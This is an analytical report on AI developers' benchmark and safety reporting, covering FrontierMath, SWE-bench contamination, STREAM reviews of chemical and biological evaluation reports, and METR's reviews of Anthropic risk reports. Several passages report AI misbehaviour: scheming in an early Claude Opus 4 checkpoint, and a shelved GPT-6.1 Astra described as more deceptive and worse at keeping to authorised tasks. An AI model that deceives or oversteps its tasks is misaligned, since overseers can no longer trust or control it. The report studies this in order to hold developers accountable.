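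OpenAI had solutions to most of the 290 problems in the April test, so the test could not settle whether its models had memorised answers. It is still some evidence against memorisation, because a model that had learned the answers should do well in any scaffold, and both o3-mini and the released o3 did poorly in Epoch AI's. Fourteen mathematicians who read 29 of o3-mini's reasoning records for Epoch AI also concluded that its success was "not just memorization", although OpenAI had supplied the records. None of this rules out memorisation in the December preview, which outsiders never tested on FrontierMath.

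The funding dispute is about the test's independence, a separate problem from selective reporting. OpenAI could have chosen its most flattering settings on a benchmark it had no stake in, and its access to the answers would have been a concern even if it had published every run. But having the problems and solutions did make selective reporting easier, because OpenAI could run FrontierMath privately, as often as it liked and with any settings, while its competitors had to rely on Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI still published a result that embarrassed OpenAI, so the funding doesn't seem to have silenced it.

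### How misleading the December score was

The 25.2% score was probably accurate for a system that OpenAI ran. Nobody outside OpenAI has reproduced it, but ARC Prize independently found very high scores for the December preview on another hard test, and o3-mini's scores showed a similar gap between OpenAI's setup and Epoch AI's.

The announced score didn't describe the product on sale, however. Calling it a preview is a partial defence, since OpenAI said the results were early, the settings were aggressive and the model wasn't out yet. But it also said o3 would arrive within a couple of months, and people reasonably treated the score as a forecast. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts how its author was "really freaked out" by the score, then found that o3-mini did worse on high-school competition problems than the author had in ninth grade. A fair preview would have given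 the lower score equal prominence and said what the higher one required.

OpenAI had another chance in April to tell readers that the December scores came from a different model, but the text of its *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) doesn't say so. Nor does it mention FrontierMath, the benchmark on which the company had claimed a large jump in December. It does say that o3's performance "keeps climbing" if the model can think for longer, which fits the evidence about computation. Readers could learn that the models were different from ARC Prize, which added a note to its December article on the day OpenAI released o3.

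The o3 scores don't show what models can do now. Epoch AI later measured Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 38% on the same 290 problems, well above OpenAI's disputed figure, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the hardest tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 version of the test, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores on it aren't directly comparable with the old ones, but the errors can't explain the gap between the December and April scores, because both tests used the uncorrected problems.

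## SWE-bench Verified: omitted tasks, different scaffolds and a dropped test

SWE-bench Verified scores are much easier to check than OpenAI's FrontierMath score, which few outsiders could check because the problems are secret. Anyone can download SWE-bench Verified's 500 real software bugs, and many companies and researchers have published scores on it, so we can see how much a developer's choices change the result. Developers have left out tasks and used their own scaffolds, and OpenAI eventually stopped reporting its scores on the test.

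### How the test works

Each task is based on a problem that a user reported and a programmer fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets the user's report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other set already passed and must still pass, which shows that the fix hasn't broken something else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

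The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many tasks that were unfair or impossible. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three people looking at each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of those checked. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the rest.

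*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, reports that an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the benchmark's bugs in under an hour. Nearly half of the tasks (231, by Willison's count) come from the web framework Django.

### The 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's score

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, with a score of 74.9% on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks. GPT-5's apparent narrow lead was therefore based on different sets of tasks. Anthropic had pointed out this difference in the notes to *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), before GPT-5 was released.

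A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means that GPT-5 solved about 357. Its score on the full test depends on how it would have done on the other 23:

- If it failed them all: 357 / 500 = 71.4%
- If it solved them all: (357 + 23) / 500 = 76.0%

GPT-5 would have needed to solve 16 of the 23 omitted tasks to stay ahead of Opus 4.1. If those tasks were about as hard as the rest, it would have solved 17.

Some people suspected that OpenAI had left out inconvenient tasks to get past Anthropic. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reported these suspicions, and noted that OpenAI added the 477-task disclaimer to its launch chart only afterwards, when it corrected the heights of the bars. (The original chart had drawn 69.1% and 30.8% at the same height.)

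The evidence mostly contradicts this suspicion. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists all 23 omitted tasks by name and explains that their solutions did not reliably pass on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI had left out the same 23 tasks when it launched GPT-4.1 about four months earlier, so it can't have picked them because GPT-5 failed them. The list also looks like the result of setup problems. It includes seven of the 34 tasks from matplotlib, a charting library, but only two of the 231 from Django. Trouble installing a particular project would produce that kind of cluster.

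OpenAI's presentation is easier to criticise. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* stated that the model's score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as failures. OpenAI gave no such figure for GPT-5, which the same adjustment would have put three points behind Opus 4.1.

Leaving out tasks that won't run is common. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 tasks, then fixed the problems and used all 500 for later models. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks. It calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects the real effect to be far smaller because models in other people's runs had solved 11 of the 16. For GPT-5 Mini, leaving them out would change the score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

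The two scores differed by 0.4 points, or two tasks out of 500. By Miller's formula, each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points and their difference has one of about 2.7, so the gap is no evidence that either model was better.

### How much the scaffold matters

The choice of scaffold can change a score much more than omitting 23 tasks. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. In 2024 OpenAI pointed out an even larger effect for GPT-4, whose score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier version of the test, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

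A scaffold for this test has to let the model find the right file, read it, edit it and run the code. SWE-agent, for example, shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks its edits for errors. A model trained with similar tools will do well, while one that wasn't may fail before it reaches the bug. Brand and Denain saw this in their own runs, where some models often couldn't call the tools. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in their scaffold, but DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a different one.

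The prompt is part of the scaffold too. OpenAI used a short prompt to tell GPT-5 to check its solutions thoroughly, and said the same prompt hadn't helped its previous model, o3. That is reasonable, but if a developer tries several prompts on the test itself and keeps the best one, its score will be partly tuned to those 500 tasks.

Epoch AI replaced its scaffold on February 12, 2026. The new one has a command line, a file editor modelled on Anthropic's and a patching tool modelled on OpenAI's, and it gives models a much larger token budget. When Epoch AI reran the key models, their scores improved significantly. Its old scores had therefore understated what these models could do, and its old scaffold had caused some of the earlier gap between its figures and the developers'.

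The new scaffold doesn't seem to have closed the gap completely. According to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch AI's scaffold, against 76.3% from OpenAI, and GPT-5.2 scored 74%. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* lists OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.2 as 80.0%. The blog post is vague about which version of the scaffold produced Epoch AI's two scores, so the scores don't show how much the revision helped either model.

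Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, offers a more consistent comparison in its *SWE-bench Verified*. It ran nearly every model on all 500 tasks in the same minimal scaffold, whose only tool is a command line. The table compares its results with the developers' own scores, most of which were collected in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*.

| Model | Developer's score | Vals AI's score | Gap in points |
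|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 69.0% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 69.8% | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 75.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 74.2% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.4% | 68.8% | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% | 5.6 |

All nine developer-reported scores are higher than Vals AI's. If the gaps were due to chance, we would expect some to go the other way. Developers report scores between 80.0% and 80.9% for six of the models, which makes them look tied, but Vals AI's scores for the same six are spread over ten points.

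The gaps between Vals AI's scores and the developers' don't show that the developers' numbers are inaccurate, because Vals AI didn't try to repeat the developers' tests. The gaps also reflect differences other than the scaffold. Vals AI runs models at their default settings, which for GPT-5 means medium reasoning effort, while OpenAI's table gives GPT-5's results at high effort. The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. The omitted tasks explain at most 3.5 points of GPT-5's gap.

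Changing the setup can also change how much a new model seems to improve on an older one. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5 beat o3 by less than six points, 74.9% to 69.1%. In August 2025, when Vals AI was still using SWE-agent, its *SWE-bench Benchmark* had GPT-5 at 68.8% and o3 at 49.8%, a gap of 19 points. OpenAI's setup therefore made its new model's improvement look smaller, which worked against its interest in promoting the model.

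A developer's own scaffold does not always raise its model's score. Vals AI also tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, where it scored 76.4%, compared with 82.6% in the minimal scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 88.6% in the minimal scaffold. The runs in the two products cost less than half as much per task, so the products may stop working on a task sooner. Someone who plans to use Codex should expect a score closer to 76.4%.

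### Choosing among several attempts

Some scores come from systems that try each task more than once. The most generous method counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, as in the Heron example. But someone with a real bug has no hidden tests to show which attempt worked, so a more realistic system has to choose one attempt to submit.

CodeMonkeys, a system from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write many possible fixes for each bug, along with tests to help choose between them. At least one fix was right for 69.8% of the tasks, but the system chose a right one for only 57.4%. The run cost about $2,300, or $4.60 per task. When the lab used its selection method on answers from several leading systems, the score rose to 66.2%, higher than any of those systems had achieved alone.

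Developers have used such methods for their launch scores. Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 82.0% "with parallel compute", as quoted in Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*. That 4.8-point gain is more than five times the 0.9 points that separated the six models above. For the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Brand and Denain give 62.3%, or 70.2% with a custom scaffold. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* attributes the higher figure to a system for combining several attempts. Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant, tried simpler versions but did not pursue them because the extra cost wasn't realistic for everyday use.

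Brand and Denain recommend looking at the single-attempt score, which is closer to what users of coding tools get. The benchmark's official leaderboard accepts both kinds of system, so SWE-bench also runs a separate "Bash Only" comparison that uses the same simple scaffold for every model.

### OpenAI's audit

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers stop too. It gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026): many of the remaining tasks were faulty, and models had seen some of the answers.

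OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they found. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One such task came from a code change that fixed three problems, but its description covers only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

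The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, where faults are much more likely. Those faulty tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of the full test. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025, after inspecting 40 of the tasks that none of five leading systems could solve. The two reviews used different criteria, and deciding whether a test is unfair takes a good deal of judgement.

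Not everyone accepted that the tests reject many good fixes. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR assumed that the tests reject no fix a maintainer would accept, and called this "fairly reasonable" because humans had already screened the tasks. It asked project maintainers to review fixes that had passed the tests, and its main finding was that they would have turned down many of them. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because it looked only at tasks that o3 often failed.

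The evidence of contamination is more direct. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, to see how much they could recall. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix, or the exact wording of the description, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task from its ID number alone. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks. OpenAI published examples rather than counts, so readers can't tell how many tasks each model had memorised,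 or whether one company's models had memorised more than another's.

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. In Vals AI's final results, from September 2026, 17 of the 88 entries exceed that limit. Claude Opus 5 leads with 97.0%, or 485 tasks, so it solved at least 67 of the 82. It may have remembered the answers or become very good at guessing what the hidden tests require. The audit may also have classed some solvable tasks as impossible. The score alone doesn't reveal the cause, which is a good reason not to treat 97% as a measure of programming skill.

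### Where OpenAI stood in February 2026

OpenAI was slightly behind three competitors when it dropped the test. Its figure for GPT-5.2 was 80.0%, while Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, Google 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Chinese company MiniMax 80.2% for M2.5. Claude Opus 4.5 also came first in SWE-bench's own single-scaffold comparison, which Willison wrote about four days before OpenAI's announcement.

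The 0.9-point deficit was only four or five tasks, though, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 78.0% in Vals AI's scaffold, almost level with Opus 4.6 at 78.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.8%. Vals AI's rerun therefore provides no evidence that OpenAI had a bad result to hide.

SWE-rebench, which uses recent bugs that models are unlikely to have seen in training, gives similar results. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of the benchmark's 57 February tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 64.4% at medium effort. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the best models were nearly six points apart on these tasks but only 1.3 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, and concludes that contamination had been hiding real differences. But with only 57 tasks, the standard error of a single score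 is about six points, so the wider gap is too small to support that conclusion.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder test from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The choice favored OpenAI, whose GPT-5.3 Codex is listed at 56.8% in AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro*, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 52.0%. But the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that doesn't sell models, made the same switch for its public dashboard. CAIS explained in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that the best models were approaching the ceiling of the older tests.

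Other developers kept using SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and Alibaba reported 80.4% for Qwen 3.7 Max in May. Steel.dev's leaderboard also lists scores from Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Vals AI stopped running the test on new models because scores had saturated, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

Anthropic had a considered reason to keep reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes an analysis of contamination, which two unofficial summaries describe. One summary, *SWE-bench*, says that a Claude model estimated the probability that each fix came from memory, looking for copied code and distinctive comments and ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed the suspicious fixes and recalculated the scores, using stricter and looser cut-offs.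 The other summary, *Benchmark Contamination*, reports that Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over the other models at every cut-off. The method's weakness is that a model can remember what a fix needs to do and still write the code differently. Anthropic did drop another test, MMMU-Pro, because many of its images were in the training data and Anthropic had no good way to measure the effect.

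### Was the withdrawal sound or convenient?

OpenAI probably had both technical and competitive reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified. The test's faults are specific enough for any programmer to check, and OpenAI included examples of its own model reciting answers. But OpenAI had already warned that models were "likely to be contaminated" in the August 2024 post that introduced the test, and it went on reporting scores for well over a year. It was no longer in the lead when it dropped the test.

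Outsiders can judge a developer's motives by whether it applies the same standard to tests that favour it. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The audit would be stronger evidence of good faith if OpenAI had still been ahead, but AI Stats lists Anthropic in the lead by April.

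The removal of SWE-bench Pro also shows why convenient timing is weak evidence of selective reporting. Artificial Analysis, which sells no models, had already dropped the test from its coding index in June after finding that some models copied the answers from a project's saved history. OpenAI benefited from this decision but did not make it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the change raised GPT-5.5 in Codex from 65 points to 76 and moved it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

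OpenAI's announcement has no SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.3 Codex, so readers have to rely on Vals AI's rerun. OpenAI could have settled most of the doubt about the benchmark by publishing one last score, as Anthropic did with GPQA Diamond.

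## Safety results: what release reports omit and what outside reviewers found

High coding scores attract customers, so a developer has an incentive to withhold weak ones and make its model look more capable than it is. With safety results, the incentive is often to make the model look less capable, because a high score on a test of weapons knowledge can oblige the developer, under its own safety policy, to add safeguards or delay the release.

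Different testing choices flatter the developer when the results are about safety. Suppose the 200 tasks in the Heron example had been steps in making a dangerous virus. The reassuring result would be the lowest, 62% with plain software and a single attempt. The 85% result would matter more, because someone who wants a weapon can use better software, let the model think for longer and ask four times. A developer that doesn't try very hard to get good answers out of its model will publish an accurate number that understates the danger.

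*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists, among other known problems, reporting dangerous-capability results only for models with safeguards switched on. A model scores nothing on a question it refuses, but any dangerous knowledge it has remains available to anyone who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards.

Developers sometimes want a high score on tests of dangerous abilities. Security teams will pay for a model that can hack, and OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench. But few customers want a model that is good at planning a chemical attack, and outsiders can rarely rerun tests of that ability because the questions are often secret.

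### Launches without a safety report

Google, OpenAI and xAI each launched a major model in 2025 without a safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25. It then told TechCrunch that the model was an experimental release and that a model card would follow when it became generally available. Google had already opened the model to free users, so this did not justify the delay as it would have for a prototype with a few testers. Google published a short model card on April 16 and a fuller report on June 27, three months after the first release. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti examined the fuller report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

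OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14 and said it would not write a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". That description had some basis, since the more capable o3 came out two days later with a full card. But a system card also covers risks such as how easily users can talk a model into harmful answers, and a less capable model can be easier to persuade. In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it published some of the model's safety results on a new web page.

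xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9 and called it the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly use OpenAI's reason. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the missing report. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, which meant that results existed and xAI hadn't published them. The card appeared on August 20, six weeks after the launch, and described the model's biology skills as well above those of human experts. Customers had been using the model all that time.

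The practice has since improved, so asking what a card contains is now more useful than asking whether one exists. Google and xAI published cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, respectively, within days of the models' launches in November 2025. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6.2 on November 17, 2026, the day the model came out.

### What the STREAM checklist found

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM in August 2025 to set out what a report should tell readers about chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. The checklist judges how well a developer reports a test, and not whether the test was any good. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

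| Group | Criteria | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out? |
| Test design and grading | 9 | How many questions are there? |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version did the developer test, and with which safeguards? |
| Performance | 3 | How uncertain is the score? |
| Baseline | 5 | How well do human experts do? |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion? |

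Elicitation means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out what a model can do. At most 23 of the criteria apply to a single test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three reports from that spring. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory procedures and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

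All three analysts had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own standard. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately before all three resolved any disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment, and they admit that reasonable people could score some items differently. The developers also couldn't have followed STREAM, because it didn't exist when they wrote their reports. On the other hand, Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so an average report from that spring would probably have scored lower.

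A report that combined the companies' best practices would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. On the virology test, Google reported error ranges but not human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite. Since each item left out of one report appeared in another, secrecy is a poor explanation for these omissions.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests but gave no human scores. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones, but not that it had reached expert level. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published papers and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version.

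OpenAI's report on o3 shows how a test's format can hide progress. The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to fix problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably saturated, so it didn't register the improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI picked the easier format to hide anything. OpenAI also explained clearly how it had made another test, of laboratory procedures, harder.

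None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. The most important omissions were example questions, full details of elicitation, and what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported on a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers can't tell whether the questions require textbook facts or a plan. With 33 questions, a score near 50% also has a standard error of almost nine percentage points.

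Security is a good reason for some of these omissions. A sample question about weaponising a pathogen could help someone who wants to cause harm, and the prompts that get the best answers from a model could help an attacker or a competitor. STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues counted a criterion as met when a developer did so. They also suggest blacking out the name of the pathogen and printing the rest of the question, as OpenAI did in earlier work.

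Security concerns don't explain why developers leave out the number of questions in a test or the human score, which they could often have copied from the benchmark's own paper. Nor do they explain why developers don't say in advance what result would worry them. Anthropic came closest to doing this by publishing a threshold for each test, but it didn't say how it would combine the results into an overall judgment. Without such a rule, a developer can look at the scores first and then decide that they are acceptable.

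### Safety tests on an earlier checkpoint

STREAM asks developers to report the exact model version tested because they often start safety tests before they finish training. According to OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1, the company's tests for catastrophic risks and the outside testing used a "near-final" checkpoint, while other safety tests used the released version. OpenAI wrote that the changes between the two were small improvements in following instructions and formats, and that the earlier results still applied.

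Test results from an earlier checkpoint plausibly apply to the released model when the tests measure knowledge, since a little extra training on formatting is unlikely to teach a model virology. That assumption is less safe for tests of behaviour. In the *Financial Times* in April 2025, a former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the final models.

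Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 includes results from a checkpoint that differed from the released model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version and found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this advice in the card, where it also said that later training had largely removed the behaviour. The early result therefore probably made the released model look worse than it was. The case also shows that a model's behaviour can change a lot between testing and release, and presumably a model could become less honest in that time too.

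The o3 case from December 2024 had the same cause but the opposite effect on readers, because the score of a stronger preview made the product look more capable than it was. When a developer tests an earlier, weaker checkpoint for dangerous abilities, the product can be more dangerous than its card suggests. Repeating the main tests on the final version would show whether it is, but this takes time when the developer has the least to spare. McCaslin and colleagues note that tight commercial schedules already put testers under intense pressure and make errors more likely.

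### GPT-6.1 Astra and the models that never get a card

A developer can also withhold a model because of a bad safety result. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

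Safety tests are meant to keep models that fail them from being released, and customers are better off for it. But as a result, system cards mostly describe models that passed. Someone who read every published card would overestimate how well AI training usually turns out, just as a survey of licensed drivers would overestimate how many people pass the driving test the first time.

The filter also makes the passing scores look slightly better than they should. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it misbehaves in at most 5% of 200 test runs. A model with a true rate of 6% should fail, but by chance it will pass about 34% of the time. If the developer retrains it twice without really changing anything, and tests it each time, the chance that at least one of the three versions passes is

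1 − (1 − 0.34)³ ≈ 71%

The card for that version would report 5% or less, but customers would get 6%. Part of any improvement may be real, as with Meta's private variants, and readers could better judge how much if the card said how many earlier versions had failed.

OpenAI did better than that minimum in one respect, because the public knows that it rejected GPT-6.1 Astra and roughly why. OpenAI made some sacrifice in rejecting the model, and it said in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The case is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, but it doesn't show how many other models, there or elsewhere, failed such tests without outsiders hearing about it.

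### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover the dangers from its models as a group rather than those from a single launch. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz found the August 2026 edition reassuringly frank, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". The research organisation METR was able to check part of that assumption.

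METR had already criticized the February edition, which argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

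In its August report, Anthropic said its staff were already doing research considerably faster with AI's help, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) and others repeated this publicly. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR found in the private figures that one leading indicator put the factor at 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

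The public sentence was accurate on that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two, and it was also consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. It omitted how close the estimate was to two and that the true factor could easily exceed two.

That omission matters because a doubling in the pace of progress is a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI rather than, say, more computing power. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But METR also considered it plausible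 that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which a reader of the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

This is one of the clearest cases so far, because an outsider saw both the published and the unpublished version. The usual excuse of commercial secrecy doesn't fit very well. Anthropic had already told competitors that the factor was below two, and admitting that it might be slightly above two would hardly have helped them build better models. Still, both sentences were cautious, and Anthropic itself gave METR the text that revealed the difference.

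### What METR could see and what it could publish

Alongside the review, METR published its own estimate of Anthropic's pace. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times and that other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9. News coverage left out much of this caution. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says in its summary that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

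This estimate doesn't prove the August report was wrong. It covers a later month and measures how fast the models improve, whereas the August sentence was about how much AI speeds up research. The evidence on the August report comes from the private version and the 1.97 figure.

The estimate does show how much launches can leave out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the company's rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That argument fails once the unreleased models are included, so a reader with every published score, all of them accurate, could still have missed the acceleration.

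METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR reported this explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish accepted that the redactions would make the work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them, saying that the details had commercial value and could help rival labs speed up.

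The reasoning is stronger here than for the August sentence. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could speed up the whole industry, which is the risk the assessment is about. But readers can't tell a redaction that protects a research method from one that protects Anthropic's reputation. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and describe where they affected its conclusions.

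Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, reports that at the start of November Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra judged from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

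METR's access and its freedom to publish have varied from one review to the next:

| Review in 2026 | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1 | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it |
| Misalignment section of the August report, October 20 | The internal version of the report | Redact any part, or veto publication |
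| Speed of AI research, November 5 | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information |

In the second case, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. But a right of veto filters results in the same way as leaving a model unreleased, because readers would never see a review that Anthropic had blocked. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that Anthropic doesn't use its powers to suppress bad news. METR also took no payment for the November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

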